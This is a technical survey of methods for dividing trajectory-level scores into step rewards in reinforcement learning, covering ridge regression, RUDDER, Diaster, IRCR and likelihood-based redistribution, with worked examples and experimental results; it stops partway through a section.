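# Recovering step-by-step rewards from past trajectories: methods and limits

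## Recovering rewards from past trajectories: the problem and the terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical reward. Normally the designer supplies a reward for each decision, and the program searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Recovering rewards from past trajectories is the reverse problem of working out what each step in a record of past actions was worth. If the record includes an overall score, the task is to divide that score among the steps; if it contains only the behaviour, the task is to find rewards that would explain it.

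The problem arises because people can often judge a whole course of action easily but its parts only with great effort. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car. A person can score a whole drive, but scoring every moment of it is so tedious that they may refuse or take too long to be useful. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of molecule design, where nobody can evaluate the target property until the last modification is complete. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a mobile health app that makes several activity suggestions in a day, which together affect one outcome, the user's commitment to being active that day.

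### States, actions and returns

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a program, robot or person. At each step it is in some state, which describes its situation, and it takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state. If the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there, the setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns each state either an action or a probability for each available action.

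An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it. The step reward r(s, a) is the number assigned to taking action a in state s. A trajectory's return is the sum of its step rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Many treatments also reduce later rewards by a discount factor. For example, with a factor of 0.99, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, values a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps at 0.86. For episodes of a known, fixed length, the factor can be 1, so that every reward counts in full.

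### A two-step example

Take a task with two decisions and no discounting. Every episode starts in state A, where action L leads to state B and action R leads to state C. At B or C the agent picks x or y, and the episode ends. That makes four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | True step rewards (hidden) | Return (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| L, then x | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| L, then y | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| R, then x | 0 + 4 | 4 |
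| R, then y | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The learner (the person or program that works on the record) has the right-hand column but not the middle one. There are six unknown step rewards (L and R at A, x and y at B, and x and y at C) but only four scores. Even a complete and noiseless record is therefore two equations short, and many sets of step rewards fit it. For example, raising L by one and lowering both rewards at B by one changes no score. The shortfall is usually greater in larger problems, since a trajectory of a thousand steps still provides only one score. Ren and colleagues call the fitting problem ill-posed for this reason.

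### Records with a score and records without

Efroni and colleagues call the scored kind of record trajectory feedback. At the end of each episode, the learner receives the list of states and actions and a single number, the sum of the step rewards. Return decomposition means learning step rewards that add up to that number. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea for tasks with long delays. Reward redistribution is a broader term for any method that moves a delayed score onto earlier steps, whether or not the total stays the same. Both produce a proxy reward, a learned substitute for the true step reward.

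An unscored record contains only behaviour. Suppose an observer sees an agent in the example go R and then x every time, but never learns that this trajectory has a return of 4. If the agent always acts optimally for its own reward, the observer can infer that R followed by x has a return at least as high as each of the other three trajectories, but not how much higher, if at all. Inferring reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes it as inverting a model of how the demonstrator plans.

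The inference depends heavily on this behavioural model. An agent that went R out of habit would leave the same record, and the inference about its reward would be wrong. Scored records need no such assumption, since a clumsy trajectory with a low score is useful data too. IRL also needs good demonstrations. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) note that these can be expensive or hard to obtain.

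### Training a policy and explaining behaviour

Step rewards have two main uses. The first is training a new policy, which is hard when scores are delayed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning, a standard training method, needs a number of updates exponential in the length of the delay to correct its bias. A proxy reward at every step can remove much of that difficulty. The second use is explaining past behaviour, by working out which steps earned the score or what the agent was trying to achieve.

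Training is by far the less demanding of the two. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that the optimal policies stay the same however each trajectory's return is divided among its own steps. In the running example, each of the last two columns below adds up to the same four returns as the true rewards, so both leave the optimal policies unchanged.

| Step | True reward | Whole score on the last step | Change in expected score |
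|---|---|---|---|
| L at A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R at A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x at B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| y at B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x at C | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| y at C | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The right-hand column rewards each step with the change it made to the expected return, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues regard as ideal for training. It assumes an agent that chooses between x and y by tossing a coin. This agent's expected return is 2 after L, the average of 3 and 1, and also 2 after R. If the agent had always picked x, L would have received a reward of 3 and R a reward of 4. So these rewards depend on how the agent chooses its actions as well as on what the steps were worth.

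Either column works for training, because R followed by x scores highest in both. But both fail as explanations, because they give L and R the same value even though L earned 1 and R earned 0. This error matters once the task changes. If the episode ended after the first step, L would be the right choice, by 1 to 0, but someone relying on either proxy would have no reason to prefer it.

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for when this kind of ambiguity matters. Let f be the function that turns a reward into the data it would produce, and g the function that turns a reward into the answer somebody wants. The data suffice if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g. In the example, f gives the four returns, so the condition holds when g gives the best policy but not when g gives the reward for L.

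Proxy rewards can be wrong over large areas without harming training. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, trained an agent on a 50-by-50 grid where the only score was the negative of its final distance from a goal. The learned rewards were sensible along the diagonal from start to goal and imprecise in the two far corners. This didn't harm training because the best route never enters those corners, but the rewards there would have misled anyone who used them to infer what the task valued. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, draw a related distinction between reward as the definition of a task and reward as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Rewards that help an agent learn a task may still define it poorly.

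### The sum assumption

Most of these methods share an assumption, which Ren and colleagues write as an approximate equality:

score of the trajectory ≈ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1)

The first claim is that the score is a sum with one term per step, and the second is that each term depends only on the state and action at that step. Both hold for the distance a robot runs. Each stride adds some distance, which depends on the robot's current posture and speed and on how it moves its legs, but not on the distance already covered. Ren and colleagues also list the time a journey takes and the number of products made in an interval as examples.

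The assumption fails for a task that succeeds only if every step does, because the score is then a product of the step results. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers a process of 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is about 37%.

A two-step example shows why no sum of step rewards can reproduce such a score. Suppose each step is either good or bad, and the trajectory scores 1 if both are good and 0 otherwise. The returns of good-good and bad-bad add up to 1, while those of good-bad and bad-good add up to 0. But if each return were a sum of step rewards, the two totals would be equal, because both would contain the same four step rewards (for a good first step, a bad first step, a good second step and a bad second step).

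Adding information to the state can solve this problem. If the state records whether everything has gone right so far, a reward of 1 on a successful last step reproduces the score exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives an everyday example in which bringing coffee earns a reward only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. A state that lists only current requests and deliveries is not enough to determine that reward. The state can in principle hold the entire past, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and then almost no two trajectories have a state in common. In the all-or-nothing case, adding to the state also does little to explain the score, since the whole score is still placed on the final step.

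Some goals cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Abel and colleagues prove this using cases that include an environment with two states and two actions. Of the four possible policies, the designer considers three equally acceptable and one bad, but any reward that makes those three optimal also makes the bad one optimal. They also provide an algorithm that takes a task and an environment, decides whether a suitable reward exists, and returns one if it does. However, someone with only old trajectories generally doesn't have the task to use as input.

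A good fit to the scores also gives little assurance that they are sums of step rewards. Because B and C are separate states in the running example, its six unknowns can match any four returns, including those of an all-or-nothing task. We should use knowledge of how the scoring works to decide whether the scores are sums before fitting anything.

### Which data call for which method

Many real records have fewer than one score per step but more than one per trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies episodes divided into equal segments, with feedback at the end of each segment given either as the sum of its rewards or as a yes-or-no result. Sum feedback is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning when every step is its own segment, and the same as trajectory feedback when the whole episode is one segment.

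A yes-or-no label for a whole episode requires a different model. Chatterji and colleagues consider a robot folding clothes, where it is easy to check the finished pile but hard to assign a reward to each movement. They do not assume that an underlying step reward exists. Instead, they describe the trajectory with a set of numerical features, take a weighted sum of them, and pass it through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability of success.

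Language models' chains of reasoning are often judged only on the final answer, and one mistake can invalidate every later step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a chain as correct only if every step is correct, and use this rule to train a process reward model (a model that scores intermediate steps). *Stop Summation* (2025) likewise replaces the sum of rewards over steps with the minimum.

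A set of unscored trajectories may come with a few expert trajectories. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) covers methods that give each step a proxy reward based on how close its state is to the expert's states. These rewards are used to train an agent. A high reward means that the agent's state at that step was similar to the expert's, but it doesn't show what the expert was trying to achieve.

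| What the record holds | Method to try first | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical score per trajectory | Return decomposition | The score is a sum of step rewards |
| The same, but long trajectories and few scores | Randomized return decomposition, or spreading the score evenly | Rough step values are good enough, as they often are for training |
| A sum for each segment | Return decomposition, segment by segment | The sum assumption within each segment |
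| A yes-or-no verdict per trajectory | A logistic model of success | The chosen features capture what the verdict depends on |
| A final answer, right or wrong, that needs every step to be right | A process reward model built on the weakest step | A wrong final answer means a wrong step, and a right one means none |
| Behaviour without scores | Inverse reinforcement learning | A behavioural model that fits the agent |
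| Unscored trajectories and a few by an expert | Proxy rewards from closeness to the expert | The expert's states are worth imitating |

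## Fitting step rewards to trajectory scores

When every recorded trajectory has a numerical score, there are two main ways to divide that score among the steps. One treats each score as a sum of unknown step rewards and solves for them by regression. The other trains a model to predict the final score after each step, and uses the change in the prediction as that step's reward. In the running example, both methods reproduce all four scores exactly but get every step reward wrong.

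### Regression on sums

Regression begins by turning each trajectory into a list of counts. Every state-action pair gets a column, and the entry in that column is the number of times the trajectory visited the pair. The running example needs six columns:

| Trajectory | L at A | R at A | x at B | y at B | x at C | y at C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, then x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
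| L, then y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R, then x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| R, then y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In longer episodes, the count for a state-action pair can exceed one, because the agent may return to a state and repeat an action there. The counts leave out the order of the steps, but order doesn't affect the score if the score is the sum of the step rewards.

Multiplying each count by the reward for its column and adding along the row gives the return. Real scores are often noisy, so an exact match may not exist. Efroni and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which looks for the step rewards r that make this quantity as small as possible:

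(d₁·r − v₁)² + (d₂·r − v₂)² + … + λ × (sum of the squared step rewards)

Here dᵢ is the row of counts for trajectory i, vᵢ is its score, and dᵢ·r is the sum of its step rewards. The positive number λ sets how heavily large rewards count against a solution. The minimum has a closed form:

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ Dᵀv

D stacks the rows of counts, v lists the scores and I is the identity matrix. For each pair, Dᵀv holds the total score of the trajectories that visited it, counted once per visit. DᵀD records how often any two pairs occurred in the same trajectory, and multiplying by the inverse separates each pair's contribution from those of the pairs it occurred with. Without the penalty, the formula would fail on the example because four scores can't determine six unknowns, so DᵀD has no inverse.

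Setting the derivatives to zero gives L = 4/(3 + λ), x at B = (3 − L)/(1 + λ) and y at B = (1 − L)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, L and x at B both equal 1 and y at B equals 0, so the fitted rewards predict scores of 2 and 1, while the recorded scores are 3 and 1. As λ approaches zero, the predicted scores approach the recorded ones, and the rewards approach 4/3 for L, 5/3 for x at B and −1/3 for y at B. In the same limit, the rewards on the other branch approach 4/3 for R, 8/3 for x at C and −4/3 for y at C.

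Of all the sets of rewards that match the four scores, this one has the smallest sum of squares, about 15.3 compared with 21 for the true rewards. A vanishing penalty selects among these sets only by their sum of squares, and there is usually no reason to think that the true rewards have the smallest.

The preference for small rewards also makes a first step's share of its trajectories' average score depend on how many continuations the record contains, regardless of the step's true reward. Suppose n different second steps follow a first step, and none of them occurs anywhere else. The fitted reward for the first step is then n/(n + 1) times the average score of the n trajectories. L has two continuations with an average score of 2, so its fitted reward is two-thirds of 2, or 4/3. With nine continuations, it would be nine-tenths of the average.

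Recording the same trajectories again doesn't help. A hundred copies of each have the same effect as dividing λ by a hundred, which brings the fit closer to the scores and the rewards closer to 4/3, 5/3 and −1/3. Missing trajectories make the problem worse. If nobody had recorded L followed by y, the fit would split the score of 3 evenly, assigning 1.5 each to L and x at B, and zero to y at B. It would then predict 1.5 for the missing trajectory, which actually scores 1.

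Regression has practical advantages. It uses the visits that occurred, so the learner doesn't need to know the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. For a fixed record, one calculation is enough. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs about a trillion. That is manageable once but awkward after every episode, and Efroni and colleagues also offer a version of their algorithm that repeats the computationally heavy part only rarely.

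Noise is a bigger obstacle in long episodes. If each step's reward varies independently between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the total can be as large as half the square root of the number of steps. That is 5 for 100 steps and 50 for 10,000, while the step reward being estimated is never more than 1.

### Replacing the counts with a neural network

Counting visits doesn't help with a robot whose joint angles never repeat exactly, because no two trajectories share a state and ridge regression splits each score evenly among the steps. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a neural network that takes in states and actions and outputs a reward for each step. Training minimizes the same squared error as before, so that the outputs along each trajectory add up to roughly the recorded score. Since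 similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, what the network learns from one trajectory also informs the rewards it assigns to similar steps in others.

Their preferred network is a Transformer, the design behind current language models. It can draw on any earlier part of a sequence, so although the score is still a sum of terms, each term can depend on everything that has happened so far. This is necessary when, for example, coffee earns a reward only if someone has asked for it. The reward for a step must not depend on later steps, because that would make their rule for updating the policy wrong.

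This flexibility leaves the step rewards even less determined. At the last step the network has the whole trajectory as input, so it can fit perfectly by assigning the entire score to that step and zero to all the others. The squared error doesn't penalise this solution, although the learner is left with the same delayed score it started from.

A poor fit could also mislead the policy. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues calculate the part of the score that the learned rewards don't account for and credit it to every action in the trajectory. The updates are then correct on average however bad the fit is, though a bad fit makes them noisier.

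They tested the method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simulator normally supplies a reward at every step, but they withheld these and revealed only the sum at the end. The comparison was with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, and with published results for the cross-entropy method, which tries out many policies and keeps those with the best total scores. After five million steps the scores were:

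| Task | PPO with the final score only | PPO with learned step rewards | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 437 | 1,462 | 97 |
| Walker2d | 266 | 3,217 | 205 |
| Humanoid | 516 | 2,209 | 426 |
| Humanoid-Standup | 44,673 | 82,579 | about 96,000 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 135 | 17 |

The gains over PPO are large, although on Humanoid-Standup the cross-entropy method did better without dividing the score into step rewards. These figures measure how well the robots performed after training, so they are evidence that the learned rewards were useful, but only weak evidence that they resembled the simulator's own rewards. In further tests on Walker2d, the Transformer beat two other network designs, but all three beat PPO alone. Keeping the best earlier trajectories in the training data alongside recent ones also helped.

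### Rewarding changes in the forecast

RUDDER, the 2018 method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, works from predictions. A network reads the trajectory one step at a time and, after each step, predicts the final score. Write g₀ for its prediction after the first step, g₁ after the second, and so on to g_T after the last. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction:

reward for step t = g_t − g_(t−1)

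If the prediction before the first step counts as zero, the rewards add up to

g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (g_T − g_(T−1)) = g_T

In the sum of the step rewards, every earlier prediction is added once and subtracted once, so only the last one remains. The total is right whenever the last prediction is right, even if all the others were poor. If the last prediction differs from the trajectory's score, Arjona-Medina and colleagues add the difference as one extra reward at the end. Every trajectory then keeps its original return, so the best policies stay the same.

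In the running example with a coin-tossing agent, the best prediction before the first move is 2, the average of the four scores. It is still 2 after either L or R, and the score is known after the second step. For L followed by x, the score is 3, so the prediction changes by 0 and then by 1. These changes add up to only 1, so the starting prediction of 2 must also be credited to a step for the rewards to add up to the score. Crediting it to the first step gives rewards of 2 for L and 1 for x at B, the same values as in the earlier column for the change in expected score.

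| Step | True reward | Ridge regression, vanishing penalty | RUDDER, random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L at A | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| R at A | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| x at B | 2 | 5/3 | 1 |
| y at B | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |
| x at C | 4 | 8/3 | 2 |
| y at C | 0 | −4/3 | −2 |

Both methods wrongly give L and R equal rewards. They agree because both average over the same continuations, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result. The table's gaps between x and y are reliable, however. In every column, x beats y by 2 at B and by 4 at C. Two trajectories that differ only in their last step must differ in score by exactly this gap, so any method that fits the scores will recover it.

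RUDDER's rewards also shift more with the agent's behaviour than the ridge solution does. If the agent chose x nine times out of ten at B, RUDDER would give 2.8 to L, only 0.2 to x and −1.8 to y. The ridge solution would stay the same, because with a vanishing penalty it doesn't matter how often each trajectory occurs as long as all four do. If the agent always chose x, RUDDER's forecast would already account for x before it was chosen, so x would get no reward.

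### The condition for an optimal redistribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The RUDDER column meets this condition for the coin-tossing agent because the next reward is equally likely to be 1 or −1 after L, and 2 or −2 after R. The true rewards don't meet it, since the expected later reward is 1 after L and 2 after R. The ridge solution doesn't meet it either, since the expected later reward is 2/3 after both L and R.

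The condition makes Q-values easier to estimate. Many algorithms estimate the Q-value of an action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state and then follows its policy. The Q-value equals the expected immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, and delayed scores are difficult to learn from because of the later rewards. If the expected later rewards are zero, the learner can estimate the Q-value by averaging the immediate rewards for that action in that state. The resulting values differ from the original Q-values by an amount that depends only on the state, so they rank the actions in each state in the same order.

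An equivalent statement shows why RUDDER uses differences. With Q-values calculated from the original delayed score, a redistribution is optimal when the expected reward at each step is

Q(current state, current action) − Q(previous state, previous action)

A perfect forecaster would output these Q-values, so the changes in its forecast would be the optimal rewards. These rewards are optimal only for the policy that produced the Q-values, so the network has to keep learning as the policy improves. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same condition to the reasoning of language models.

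The formula can mislead anyone who uses it to explain an outcome, because chance may have helped determine the current state between the two Q-values. Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduce their method with the example of someone who repairs pocket watches and sells them. Suppose bad weather delays a delivery. The forecast profit falls at that step, and the formula assigns the loss to whatever the agent was doing then. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares methods against a list of desirable properties and finds that RUDDER's credits add up to the return, but that actions with no causal effect can still receive credit. This does limited harm in training, because every action available in the bad-weather state takes the same loss. But an explanation based on these credits would blame a step that did not cause the loss.

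### Making the forecast move early

RUDDER depends on the forecast changing when the important action happens, but training may not lead an ordinary network to do this. If the last state includes a counter of the points earned so far, the network can predict the score perfectly from the counter without learning which actions raised it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". They address it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states and actions, so that it has to detect an event when it occurs and store it in memory.

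The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates an internal memory as it reads a sequence. By default the memory and the forecast stay the same, so uneventful steps receive no reward. A network without memory predicts the score afresh from each state, and small errors that differ between states become spurious rewards. An LSTM's successive forecasts rely on the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other.

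In the Atari experiments, the main training loss is the squared error of the last forecast. The total loss also includes the average squared error over all forecasts and the losses from several other prediction tasks, at a tenth of the weight. Penalizing errors in every forecast encourages the network to register an event as soon as it can.

### What the RUDDER experiments found

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first built three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid, and only the first two affect its reward. Moving up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end. Any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The agent has to learn to accept an early loss for a larger gain 18 moves later.

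*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* ran 100 trials for each length of delay and measured how many episodes an agent needed to reach 90% of the best expected return. RUDDER needed fewer episodes than every rival on all three tasks, with p-values below 10⁻⁸, and its advantage grew roughly exponentially with the delay. Since the tasks were built around the rivals' known weaknesses, the results are better evidence for the theory than for RUDDER's performance on an arbitrary problem.

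The Atari experiments were a broader test. Across 52 games, with three training runs each, PPO with RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO without it in 23. The first four games below are the ones that they singled out for their delayed rewards:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
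| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |
| Asteroids | 310,505 | 154,479 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |

The successes make sense because the agent received credit for useful steps, such as surfacing to refill its oxygen in Seaquest and moving towards the treasure in Venture. The failures mostly came from the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert and fell into explaining away in Double Dunk. Since the method roughly tripled the score in one game and halved it in another, it is worth trying when delayed reward is clearly the problem, but risky as a default.

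### Cutting episodes into pieces

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) later introduced Diaster, a compromise between valuing every step separately and predicting the whole score at once, in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*. Diaster cuts each trajectory at a random point and trains a recurrent network to value the two pieces so that their values add up to the score. Each cut gives an equation with two unknown values instead of one for every step, and a long trajectory provides many equations because it can be cut in many places. The value of a piece doesn't have to be a sum over its steps, so the network can take account of their order.

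The reward for a step is again a difference, the value of the trajectory up to and including that step minus its value just before. This difference can depend on the entire history, so Lin and colleagues train a second network to predict it from the current state and action alone. In effect, the second network averages over the histories that lead to the same state, so the step rewards match the scores on average but may not match the score of each trajectory. The running example is too short to show any benefit, since cutting a two-step episode in the middle gives the same four equations as regression.

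Lin and colleagues tested Diaster on seven MuJoCo tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. It beat RUDDER on all seven. On most of them it also learned faster than Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), which spreads scores evenly, and randomized return decomposition (RRD), which fits random subsets of the steps. IRCR and RRD both did slightly better than Diaster on Humanoid-Standup.

On the four tasks where the number of cuts was varied, one or five cuts worked best. Performance was unacceptable both with no cuts, where the network only learned to predict the total, and with a cut after every step, which turned the method into step-by-step regression. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that even a network that scored single steps improved on PPO in Walker2d, because PPO learned almost nothing there from the final score alone.

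When Lin and colleagues removed the second network and trained directly on the differences, performance fell on all four tasks. Standard training algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and they work less well when rewards also depend on a hidden history.

Lin and colleagues also checked the learned rewards themselves, which few of these experiments do. In four tasks where the aim is to move forward, they plotted each step's reward against the distance the robot moved in that step. Longer movements almost always received higher rewards, which is the correct order, but this doesn't establish that the size of each reward was correct.

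### Modelling uncertainty in the rewards

All the methods so far output one number per step, with no measure of its uncertainty. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) gives each state-action pair a normal distribution, with a mean μ for the expected reward and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty.

To train the model, they take each step in turn and leave it out. They draw a random reward for every other step from its distribution and subtract these from the trajectory's score. The remainder is the reward that the left-out step would need for the total to come out right. The loss for the step is

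log σ + (remainder − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger σ reduces the penalty for a large error but raises the first term, so the best σ for a given error is the size of that error. In practice, the model fits steps closely where σ is small and makes smaller corrections where it predicts more noise. With every σ fixed at 1 and no random draws, the loss reduces to ordinary squared error.

Without the random draws, a single trajectory can't show which of its steps was unpredictable. The gap between the remainder and μ is the same for every step, because it equals the error in the trajectory's total. The model can learn which steps are unpredictable only from trajectories that share some steps and differ in others. In the running example, the scores are noiseless and an exact fit exists, so the loss falls without limit as all the standard deviations shrink towards zero. The method therefore needs a minimum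 σ on such data.

Xiao and Jiao tested the method on six simulated control tasks and report that it outperformed RRD, the only other method in the comparison, on most of them. The gains were clearest in Hopper, Humanoid and Walker, where consecutive rewards are strongly correlated, and Xiao and Jiao attribute this to the method's ability to model dependence between steps. That explanation is doubtful because the mean and standard deviation for each step still depend only on its own state and action, and the model still adds the rewards up. Ordinary step rewards can also be correlated from one step to the next simply because a robot's posture changes little between them. The results support using the method when scores are noisy, but they don't show that it handles rewards that depend on history.

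### Newer tests against causal methods and explanations

In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) tested RUDDER against a method for finding the decisions that matter, using a version of the pocket-watch problem. At the first step, the agent sees a watch of one of four brands and decides whether to repair it. Its actions over the next 50 steps have no effect, but random transport costs build up, and the profit arrives only at the end. Calculated from the published settings, the expected gain from a repair is 3.5 for two brands and −1.5 for the other two, while the profit on a single watch has a standard deviation of about 11.

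The rival method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If the rate of change depends on the action, the method treats that part as under the agent's control. It then marks the decisions that change that part and, for each brand, averages the final returns that follow each choice. Over 20 runs, it needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make the right first decision 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER (p < 0.001). It also correctly identified which parts of the state the agent controlled in all 20 runs.

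The difference is solid for this task, but the task suits the better-performing method unusually well. The state has five parts, there are two actions, and a single decision determines everything the agent can influence. Once the method has found that decision, it can average whole returns instead of dividing the score among steps. That isn't enough when a record has many interacting decisions. Selvakumar also tried a related method on a language-model agent, but ran each version only once and did not include RUDDER, so that experiment has little bearing on this comparison.

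Outside knowledge can also supply information that the trajectory scores lack. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) gave complete trajectories to a language model and asked it which earlier events explained each outcome. A fixed rule then moved the reward to those events in proportion to the weights the model gave them, keeping the total the same. They compared this method with LaRe, a form of return decomposition in which a language model chooses the features and a network learns to turn them into scores.

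In Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools, the explanations and LaRe led to similar scores when episodes lasted at most 150 steps. At 1,000 steps, the explanations led to about twice LaRe's score. In WordCraft, where players combine items to make new ones, all the methods solved the easier puzzles. On the harder ones, the explanations worked almost as well as providing the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned. The experiments did not include RUDDER, so they give no direct evidence about it, but they suggest that fitting scores alone becomes a poor strategy as episodes get longer. Both games also follow a logic that a language model has learned in training. In an unfamiliar domain, its explanations could be plausible but wrong, and because the rule preserves the total, the step rewards would still add up to the trajectory's score.

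### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

For short episodes with a manageable list of states, ridge regression is the natural starting point. It takes little compute, has a closed-form solution, and makes it easy to see why a step received its reward. Longer episodes have noisier scores and more ways to divide each score among the steps. Lin and colleagues' results favour Diaster with a few cuts at around 1,000 steps. RUDDER is harder to justify at that length because it relies on an LSTM. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences, and they trained theirs on stretches of 512 steps in the Atari experiments.

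The best reason to prefer a sequence model is that a step's value can depend on the steps before it. Take the earlier task that scores 1 if both of its steps are good and 0 otherwise. The best fit from regression on sums predicts 0.75 for good-good, 0.25 for either mixed trajectory and −0.25 for bad-bad. Each prediction is off by 0.25, and more data won't change that. A forecaster can fit the scores exactly. If each step is equally likely to be good or bad, a good first step raises the forecast to 0.5, and the second step then moves it to 1 or 0. After a bad first step, the forecast is 0 whatever the second step is. A good second step therefore gets a reward of 0.5 after a good first step and 0 after a bad one, which no fixed reward could reproduce.

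The amount of computation rarely determines which method to use unless the record is large. Neural regression has to process every step of a trajectory to calculate one error, and RUDDER and Diaster have to process the steps in order. Each time the likelihood method leaves out a step, it makes a random draw for each remaining step. That comes to about a million draws for a trajectory of 1,000 steps, although a computer can do them in parallel.

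In regression, the clearest sign of failure is a training error that persists however large the network is, as in the all-or-nothing task. If the training error is small but the error on held-out trajectories is large, the model has memorised scores instead of learning what steps are worth. Large rewards of opposite sign that nearly cancel are another warning sign, since their sum can match the score even when both are badly wrong.

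It helps to plot RUDDER's forecast along a few trajectories. If the forecast stays flat and jumps at the very end, explaining away has probably occurred and the score is still assigned to the last step. If it rises and falls when nothing important happens, those changes are spurious rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a partial safeguard into their Atari system. On a scale where scores run from −10 to 10, the redistributed rewards get full weight when the final forecast is exact and none when it is off by 2 or more, and the original rewards get the remaining weight. This catches a bad forecast of the total, but a forecaster can pass the check and still credit the wrong steps, because the earlier forecasts cancel out of the sum.

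## Spreading the score evenly, and the methods in between

Regression and forecasting both train a model to work out which steps earned the score. Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR) instead credits every step of a trajectory with the whole score, and the reward for a state-action pair is the average of the credits it has received. Steps that often occur in good trajectories therefore get high rewards. Randomized return decomposition (RRD) lies between this averaging and regression, and a number, K, sets how close it is to each.

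### Deriving the averages

Gangwani and colleagues derive IRCR by changing what the agent maximises. Normally, a policy is as good as the average return of the trajectories it produces. They replace each trajectory's return with the average return of past trajectories that overlap with it. To find an overlapping trajectory, pick a step of the new trajectory at random, with later steps less likely by the discount factor γ, and then pick a past trajectory that contains the same state and action. Let g(s, a) be the average return of all past trajectories that contain the pair (s, a). The expected result of this procedure is

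(1 − γ) × [g(s₀, a₀) + γ g(s₁, a₁) + γ² g(s₂, a₂) + …]

The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Dropping it leaves an ordinary discounted return with g as the step reward, which any standard training algorithm can maximise.

In the running example, with no discounting and each trajectory recorded equally often, g is 2 for L and 3 for x at B. L followed by x has a true score of 3, but its smoothed score is 2.5, the average of the two g values.

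Dividing each trajectory's score evenly among its steps gives the same averages, apart from a constant factor. If every trajectory has T steps and each step receives 1/T of the score, a pair's average share is g/T. An even split is a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about which steps matter. It is also common in practice. *RREDCoT* points out that the usual policy-gradient methods for training reasoning models spread the final reward uniformly over the whole sequence.

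IRCR's rewards don't add up to the original score, so when episodes differ in length, a longer trajectory can receive more total reward than a shorter one with a better score. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the algorithm below, two steps worth 0.5 each total more than a single step worth 0.9.

### The algorithm for tables and for robots

For small problems, IRCR keeps a list of returns for every state-action pair. Whenever the agent takes an action, the algorithm looks up the list for that pair, rescales each return and averages the results:

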